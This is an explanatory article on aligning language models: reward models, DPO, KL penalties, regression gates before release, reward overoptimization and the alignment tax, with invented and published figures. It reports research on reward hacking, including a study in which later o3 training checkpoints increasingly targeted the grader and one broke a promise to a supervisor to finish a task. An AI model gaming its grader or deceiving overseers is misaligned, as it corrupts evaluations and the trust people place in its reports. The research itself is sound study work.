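# Checking aligned language models against capability benchmarks before release, and why a high reward score is not enough

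## How models are aligned and what a release check decides

In alignment training, developers teach a language model to follow instructions and answer in ways that people prefer. This comes after a much larger first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. As alignment training raises a score that stands for human preference, the model can lose skills, such as reading a passage accurately or translating. Developers can catch these losses by testing the new model against an earlier one, and can hold back the release if the losses are too large.

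Suppose a developer has these results. The numbers are invented.

| Measure (invented figures) | Model now in service | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward score | 1.20 | 1.85 |
| Reading comprehension, correct answers | 78.0% | 71.5% |
| Grade-school mathematics, correct answers | 84.0% | 84.4% |

The candidate is the newly trained model that the developer must decide whether to release. It is clearly better than the old model on the score that training aimed to raise, but it misses, on balance, about one reading question in fifteen that the old model would have got right.

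Real training runs produce this pattern too. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, published scores for each training stage of a model with 405 billion parameters. One stage of preference training raised its result on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a rival's, from 30.4 to 49.8. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.4 to 59.9 in the same stage. (A later stage that included mathematics training brought it up to 67.3.)

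### From base model to aligned model

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It can reproduce many facts but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which is built on the same base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

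The first step in aligning a model is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict the answers. The method is the same as in the first stage of training, but the data is much smaller and more carefully selected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is called the supervised checkpoint.

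Good answers are expensive to write, and people usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better. So the next step is to collect preference data. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the labels are fairly noisy. Many developers now have a strong language model pick the better answer instead.

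### The reward model

Nobody can ask a contractor about each of the millions of answers that a model writes during training. Developers therefore train a reward model on the preference data. This is usually a language model with an extra output layer that gives a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

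Here $D$ is the preference data, $y_w$ is the answer the judge preferred, and $y_l$ is the one the judge rejected. The reward model's adjustable parameters are $\phi$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in $D$, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The formula assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores.

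If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the scores imply a 50% chance that each is the preferred one, and the loss on that pair is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, its predicted chance is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13.

Because the loss depends only on differences between scores, a developer could add any constant to all the scores for a given prompt without changing the loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove this formally in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The 1.85 in the invented table is therefore informative only when compared with another score from the same reward model on the same prompts.

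### Training against the reward

In the reinforcement learning step, the supervised checkpoint writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the checkpoint so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The InstructGPT team used 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels. The standard objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

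$P$ is the set of training prompts. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the model at the start of this step. Papers often write it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and call it the reference policy, but a release check may compare the trained model with a different one. The first term is the reward score, the average score the model's answers get.

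The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers the trained model writes, measured in nats. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. At 3 nats, the trained model typically gives its own answers about 20 times the probability that the starting model would. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat.

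The penalty exists because the reward model learned from answers similar to the starting model's, and its scores become less trustworthy on answers unlike them. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the model may settle on a single high-scoring answer. Ouyang and colleagues included it to limit overoptimization, which means training so hard against an imperfect reward that true quality falls while the reward score still rises.

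The objective has an exact solution, which shows how $\beta$ works:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The ideal trained model $\pi^*$ multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so they add up to one. If two answers' rewards differ by 0.2, the probability of the higher-reward answer relative to the other rises by a factor of about 1.5 with $\beta=0.5$ and about 7.4 with $\beta=0.1$. When $\beta$ is small, a small error in the reward model can therefore have a large effect on behavior.

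### Direct preference optimization

Developers can also skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the exact solution above and rearranges it to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the score of one answer from the score of another. Putting this reward into the pairwise loss gives a loss on the language model itself:

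$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely. Developers can run DPO on a fixed file of pairs without sampling during training, and that simplicity has made it popular.

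The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even when the model becomes less likely to give either one. Suppose training makes the preferred answer half as likely as before and the rejected answer a tenth as likely. The gap has widened in the right direction, so the loss has fallen, but the probability taken from both answers has gone to others that no one compared. Lambert reports that both probabilities often fall in DPO, and that the practical effect is still poorly understood.

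### Rewards from checkable answers

For some tasks, a short program can replace the reward model. Lambert and colleagues gave their model 10 points when its answer passed a check and 0 otherwise, and kept the KL penalty. They used about 30,000 prompts, which covered grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a program can verify. This training has since become central to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Their training runs are longer, and according to Lambert, many drop the KL penalty, partly because a correctness check is harder to exploit than a learned reward.

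Even a sound check covers only the tasks it includes. In the Tülu 3 experiments, scores on the matching test sets rose with the reward, but the average over all evaluations did not always rise. Some runs of the 8-billion-parameter model reached 89.4% on grade-school mathematics, above the released version's 87.6%, but tended to do worse on other tests.

Commercial developers combine these methods. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing a ChatGPT update that flattered users. The post describes the same sequence of base model, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning step combines reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

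### What a regression gate does

A separate check is needed mainly because preference data cover only some tasks, while training changes the whole model. Learning to write friendlier chat answers shifts the same parameters the model uses to read a contract or translate from Finnish. If no training prompt involves those tasks, the reward score does not measure performance on them. Neither does the KL penalty, which developers compute on the same prompts. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, so even a serious loss in another language would hardly have moved the reward. When Ouyang and colleagues tested their model on public language datasets, they found that it had become worse than GPT-3, its base model, on several of them.

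A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with checkable answers that measures one skill. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school word problems. Lambert and colleagues score each response by comparing its last number with the answer key. In other benchmarks, the model must write working Python code or answer with facts from a passage.

A regression gate turns benchmark scores into a decision. ("Regression" here has the software engineer's meaning, something that used to work and now works less well.) The developer chooses a reference model, which may be the base model, the supervised checkpoint or the model now in service, and sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest drop that is acceptable. In its simplest form, the candidate passes a benchmark if

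$$S_{\text{candidate}}-S_{\text{reference}}\;\ge\;-\varepsilon$$

where $S$ is the score on that benchmark. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) classes this as a point-estimate rule, since it takes the measured difference at face value and makes no allowance for chance.

Published gates allow only small drops in accuracy. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a gate for a 4-billion-parameter model that blocks a release if accuracy on a frozen suite of general tasks falls by more than two percentage points. The sample policy in NVIDIA's *Implementing Quality Gates*, a guide to the company's evaluation software, allows a drop of one point on the most important benchmarks. The candidate in the invented table lost 6.5 points in reading, so it would fail under either limit. Its gain in reward would not change that, because the reward score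 is not part of the rule.

### Dangerous-capability tests work the other way round

News reports about AI companies testing models before release often describe dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. These tests flag scores that are too high, whereas a regression gate flags scores that are too low. A release process can include both. OpenAI, for example, lists its evaluations of mathematics, coding and chat separately from its tests for severe risks.

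Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many developers' safety frameworks include such rules, which the report describes as if-then commitments.

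Two cases from 2026 show how OpenAI responded to signs of dangerous capability. In April it classified GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) records that the model had completed a demanding cyber exercise in 2 of 10 attempts, and that OpenAI responded with deployment safeguards and a restricted access program. In August the company reported early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might be Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that this level covers models that can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a slowdown in response to that evidence and a security incident involving the company Hugging Face. The slowdown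 included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment.

Dangerous-capability tests and regression gates can't replace each other. A candidate that had become worse at everything would pass every dangerous-capability test, while the regression gates would all pass a candidate that had improved at everything, including cyberattacks. Bad prompting also affects the two checks differently. It makes a candidate score below its real ability, which can hide a danger in a dangerous-capability test. In a regression gate, the low score can look like a lost ability, and the developer may retrain a model that only needed a different prompt.

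## Why a rising reward score does not show a better model

In the invented release table, the candidate's reward score rose from 1.20 to 1.85 while it got worse at reading. The release decision leaves out the reward score, even though it is the one number that stands for what people want. The score comes from an imperfect model of human preference, and training favors the answers that this model overrates. The score also has no fixed zero, and the developer has already used it to train the candidate.

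### A proxy for human judgment

A reward model is a proxy for human judgments, and it predicts them only moderately well. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' rankings and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted which answer the unseen contractors preferred with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose rankings were in the training data and 50% for random guessing.

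Much of the remaining error may be unavoidable noise, since the contractors often disagreed with one another. Systematic errors are more serious because they recur, so the language model can learn to exploit them during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes these errors to compression. A reward model reduces truthfulness, tone, safety and everything else people care about to one number, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can get the same score. Traits that are easy to detect, such as length, an authoritative tone or neat formatting, can dominate the score because they often accompanied the answers people preferred.

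This problem is usually called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton trace the modern wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, whose 1975 paper on British monetary policy contained an earlier version of the idea.

### How training finds the errors

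A reward model can look accurate and still misdirect training if its worst errors are on answers the starting model rarely gives. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers to one prompt. The starting model gives answer A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward model correctly ranks A above B, but it gives C the highest reward because of a spurious feature.

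Suppose the rewards are 0.54 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.64 for C (these three numbers are invented). The exact solution to the training objective then gives these results for three values of $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty:

| Model | A | B | C | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Trained, $\beta=0.1$ | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
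| Trained, $\beta=0.05$ | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Trained, $\beta=0.02$ | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

With a fairly strong penalty, training mostly moves probability from B to A, and the model improves. As the penalty weakens, C becomes the most common answer. The average reward goes up in every row, including the last, where the model is much worse than when it started. Testing the reward model on the starting model's answers would have given little warning, because only one in fifty of those answers is C.

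Selection can have the same effect without any training. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The more answers there are to choose from, the more likely the winning answer's score is to greatly overstate its quality.

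Random error is less harmful than it might seem. Suppose an answer's score $s$ is its true quality $q$ plus independent noise $z$, where both follow normal distributions with mean zero. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

If quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. The score exaggerates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Quality generally falls only when the errors get worse in the direction that training pushes. Length is a common example. If longer answers were better throughout the preference data, the reward model may keep raising its scores as answers get longer, and training will lengthen them well past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this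 in other experiments with InstructGPT models, which wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

### Scores without a fixed zero

Scores from two reward models can't be compared because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Suppose one model gives two answers scores of 5 and 4, and another gives the same answers −1 and −2. Both models score the first answer one point higher than the second, but their average scores are six points apart.

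Developers often retrain the reward model between releases. If last year's model scored 1.20 on the old reward model and the candidate scores 1.85 on the new one, the developer can't conclude anything from the 0.65 difference. Some teams set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero, while Gao and colleagues set the starting model's average to zero. Those choices make charts easier to read, but they don't give two reward models the same units. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) warns that even the gap between a proxy and true quality changes with the proxy's units and offset, so the gap can't be used to compare unrelated benchmarks without calibration.

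Scoring both language models' answers with one reward model avoids the problem, but if training used that reward model, the comparison favors the candidate.

### Judging a model by the score it trained on

When a model has been trained to raise its reward score, a high score mainly shows that the training algorithm worked. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much such a score overstates the model's improvement. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and size, which performed almost identically on held-out data. On preferences between summaries, the largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

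The team then had one reward model choose the best of several answers and had the others score its choice. The reward model that chose the answer scored it higher than the others did. Reward models built on the same pretrained model also overrated it, while those built on a different one gave clearly lower scores. For both summaries and chat, two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. By the end of training, reinforcement learning had made the language model's answers suit one particular reward model, and the others increasingly disagreed about how to rank them.

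Checking results with a second reward model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their results with a larger reward model, trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, and with PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model from Google that had not seen those data. Evaluation with PaLM 2 revealed more cases in which further training made the answers worse. The larger reward model had apparently learned some of the same errors as the smaller ones.

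### The gold reward model experiment

Measuring overoptimization directly is expensive because people must judge a model's answers at many points during training. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The team set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

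They then optimized language models against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Two simple formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the square root of the KL divergence from that model. The coefficient $a$ describes the early gain, and $b$ describes how quickly overoptimization reduces it. Both coefficients depend on the method and the proxy. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinite slope.

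For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, where n is the number of samples. The team chose its prediction formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and the prediction held up when tested at up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

An example shows how the reinforcement learning formula behaves. Take invented coefficients $a=0.8$ and $b=0.4$:

| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
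|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.09 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 5.5 | 0.66 |
| 55 | 7.4 | about 0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | −1.21 |

The slope of the curve is $a-b-b\log d$. It reaches zero when $\log d=a/b-1=1$, so the gold score peaks at $d=e$, a KL divergence of about 7.4. The gain returns to zero when $\log d=a/b=2$, at a KL divergence of about 55. Other coefficients would move the peak, but under this formula the gain always disappears at $e^2$ (about 7.4) times the peak's KL divergence.

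The curve is fairly flat near the top. A developer who stops at 16 nats instead of 7.4 loses only about a tenth of the gain, but one who continues to 100 ends up with a worse model than the one they started with. The turning point can't be seen in the proxy score, which eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$ in the experiments.

Larger proxy reward models and more preference data both reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The team tested only two sizes of language model. The one with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

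Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. In their setup, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty's strength. The penalty acted like early stopping, making training settle at an earlier point on the same curve. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. This result may be sensitive to other training settings, and whether the penalty can serve as a fix is a separate question.

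The formula also suggests why collecting new preference data during training could help. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is $b\,d\log k$ higher than with one stage. In the example, two stages would add about 0.75 at $d=e$. Gao and colleagues derived this estimate but did not test it.

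Their setup leaves out human labeling errors, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. People sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they wanted, so with real preference data, the reward score may be further from what people actually want than these curves suggest. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences and also saw evaluation scores fall while the reward rose, although they too relied on automated evaluators.

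### Newer rewards show the same pattern

Many developers now use a language model to grade answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A detailed rubric might be harder to exploit than a single learned score. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o mini grading the answers. Every 20 steps, the team also had the model answer questions from a different benchmark, and both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded those answers. The team did not train against the stronger judge because it cost 20 times as much.

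On medical questions, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2% and fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much more steeply, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

A difference in strictness can't explain this. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 were harsher by a fixed amount, its scores would be lower but would still rise whenever GPT-4o mini's did. The stronger judge's own errors may have changed as the answers changed, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers and the criteria that the training judge wrongly marked as satisfied. They found signs that the model was relying on template-like shortcuts.

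The decline also appears on benchmarks scored against answer keys, without a second judge. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that with ordinary best-of-n sampling, accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark, first rises and then falls as the reward model selects from more answers.

In an extreme case, described in *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted case citations, legal jargon and words. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct. During training, the reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

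The model had not necessarily become worse at law. Its prompt called for a final line giving the answer, but the share of responses with one fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The reward kept rising with length beyond the 256-token limit on responses, so the model wrote longer responses and often ran out of room before answering. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but the 65.7% figure comes from only about 35 questions. The experiment used one model, one random seed and a deliberately crude, handwritten reward, so it is weak evidence of how often learned reward models fail this badly. It does show that a reward can rise steadily while a model becomes almost useless for its task, and that a benchmark would reveal the change immediately.

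Sahoo and Shenk also designed a warning score to detect responses that looked authoritative, whether or not they were correct. It used the same features as the reward. By the end of training, it was close to its maximum for almost every response, so it could no longer help separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Models that learn to target the grader

So far, the model has only needed to produce outputs that happen to score well. A more capable model might work out what the grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking, and uses "grader" to mean the automated process that scores a model's output. If the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a model that follows the developer's intentions will behave identically and receive the same reward.

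To test whether a model was reward-seeking, researchers created conflicts between what the grader rewards and what other parties prefer. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, articles and style guides. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. The second copy's documents swap the two styles. If both copies write code in the style that the grader supposedly rewards, the original model was probably reward-seeking.

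Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and company leadership. The increase was clear on two of the main evaluations, but results were mixed on two others, and the researchers could not establish why.

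They also tested a conflict with more at stake, using a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and can then finish the job only by using it. After training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time. When the documents swapped what the grader and leadership wanted, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

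These results come from coding tasks and from checkpoints without the safety training that would normally follow, so they may not apply to finished products. But they weaken the case for treating reward as evidence of good behavior. The late checkpoint could have earned a high reward for honesty from a grader that checked for it, and then broken its promises when it expected a different grader.

### Where the reward score is useful

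Reward scores can still be informative, particularly about models that did not train on them. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on written answers, they had to choose which checkpoint to keep. The loss on held-out examples, the standard measure, started rising after one pass through the data. But models that trained for longer got higher reward scores, and people preferred their answers. The team trained for 16 passes and chose the final supervised checkpoints by reward score, because it predicted human preferences better than the loss did. They chose checkpoints the same way for two comparison models trained on public collections of language tasks.

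This does not contradict Gao and colleagues' results. Supervised fine-tuning did not train the model to raise the reward, and choosing among a few checkpoints leaves far less room to exploit the reward model's errors than thousands of training steps do. Even in reinforcement learning, the gold and proxy scores usually rise together at first.

Some errors do no harm. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that overstates every answer's quality by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so the highest-scoring answer is the best one. In other cases, the score improves while quality stays the same. Wahi describes a production system in which a prompt change raised one of a judge's pass rates from 23.1% to 80.0%, largely because the system copied the judge's favored vocabulary. The system became no more precise at finding defects, which was its job.

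Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-n and some related methods, under certain mathematical conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. The outcome depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the answers it favors. A developer who sees only the proxy score can't tell which case applies, because selecting for that score raises it in all four.

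### Combining several reward models

If one reward model makes mistakes, a natural response is to train several and trust them only when they agree. This is called an ensemble. Suppose five reward models give an answer 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 2.2 and −0.5. The average is 1.54, which hides the disagreement. A worst-case rule uses the lowest score, −0.5. An uncertainty-weighted rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, which gives about 1.0 if the multiple is 0.5. Under either rule, the answer loses clearly to one that all five models score at 1.5. (The reward models need a common zero for any of this to work, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls each pair's scores toward zero.)

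In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested both rules in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. With ensembles of five reward models, they saw no overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, even with 12,500 answers to choose from. In reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty removed it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

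Eisenstein and colleagues, working with human preference data, were less optimistic. Ensembles helped in their experiments too, especially when the members came from separately pretrained language models. On one summarization task, an evaluator preferred summaries chosen by such an ensemble to the supervised model's 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for summaries chosen by a single reward model. But the trained models still picked up some habits that every member of the ensemble failed to penalize. In a chat task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data contained lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% of the model's answers did. In one summarization task, the summaries doubled in length. In another, which rewarded factual consistency, they became shorter and left out more of the numbers.

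The two studies probably reached different results partly because they judged success differently. Coste and colleagues used another reward model, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for specific changes in the text. They found the habits by examining the outputs and then measuring simple features, such as length and the presence of lists, without a reward model. Ensembles are good at flagging answers on which their members disagree. But when training moves the model far from the preference data, all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement then makes a bad answer look safe.

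## What alignment training costs outside the preference data

InstructGPT is the classic case of a model that people preferred even though training had made it worse at some tasks. OpenAI's contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but Ouyang and colleagues singled out four public benchmarks on which training had lowered its scores. SQuADv2 and DROP contain questions about a passage, and those in DROP often require comparing numbers or counting. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a short text. The fourth tests French-to-English translation.

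These are the scores of the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, when each prompt included a few worked examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised model | After reinforcement learning | Change from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | −17.80 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | −7.49 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | −3.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | −13.35 |

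F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. BLEU compares short runs of words in a translation with those in a reference translation. The reinforcement learning column gives scores for a model trained before the team mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage. Adding that text removed most of the losses without lowering the contractors' ratings.

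Other scores rose. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 71.1% on RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a passage. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25.1% to 75.2%.

### Defining the alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues called such losses an alignment tax. For a benchmark $b$, the tax is a difference between two scores:

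$$T_b = S_b(\text{reference model}) - S_b(\text{aligned model})$$

A positive $T_b$ is a loss and a negative one is a gain. The simple regression gate described earlier passes a candidate on a benchmark when $T_b\le\varepsilon$, so it limits the tax to $\varepsilon$.

The size of the tax, and even its sign, depends on the reference model. Measured from GPT-3, InstructGPT's tax on HellaSwag is 3.2 points. Measured from the supervised model, it is −1.8 points, a gain. Taxes add up along a chain of models, so the 17.80 points lost on SQuADv2 consist of 3.85 points between GPT-3 and the supervised model and 13.95 points between the supervised model and the final one. (This split is only approximately a split between training stages, because OpenAI started reinforcement learning from a different supervised checkpoint, which it had trained more briefly.)

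### How training on some tasks damages others

Each training step moves the parameters, which all tasks share, a small distance $\eta$ against the gradient of the training loss, $\nabla L_{\text{train}}$, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. To a first approximation, the loss on some other task then changes by

$$\Delta L_{\text{other}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{other}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{train}}$$

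If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the other task improves too. If they conflict, the other task gets worse. The training algorithm never computes $\nabla L_{\text{other}}$, so it can't correct the damage, which may build up over thousands of steps. Researchers call this forgetting. When the InstructGPT team doubled the length of reinforcement learning for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the model's scores on SQuADv2 and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them, even though the training included pretraining text.

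The same training run can improve a model on one task and harm it on a closely related one. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, studied a model with 30 billion parameters that handles English and eight Indian languages. They rewarded it for mathematics, structured output, office tool use and multiple-choice answers. They also tested it on XQuAD, which requires answering questions with words from a passage. Under the same scoring rule, the model's F1 score rose by 11.71 points in English and fell by 19.32 points in the Indian languages. Translation from English into Indian languages improved by 21.78 points, so the model did not get worse at every task in those languages.

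Raj and colleagues suggest that the mostly English training tasks helped with English tasks broadly, while Indian-language tasks benefited only if they resembled something in training. They have not tested this explanation. They also ran the two evaluations weeks apart and could not recover the exact versions of the test software, so the sizes of these changes are known less precisely than they are reported.

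Alignment can also narrow a model's outputs, because training moves probability toward answers that people approve of. This is a problem when a task requires the full range of things people might say or do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 aligned models with their base models at predicting 10,050 decisions people made in bargaining, negotiation and other multi-round games. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-shot games, where people more often do what theory recommends, the aligned model predicted better about four times as often as the base model.

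In the longer games, the base models still won five times as often as the aligned models when Shapira and colleagues gave both identical plain-text prompts, so the prompt format does not explain their advantage. The team suggests that alignment teaches models how people ought to behave and makes them less accurate about how people actually behave when they bluff or retaliate. They did not directly measure whether alignment narrowed the models' range of outputs, but they cite earlier experiments in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made outputs much less varied.

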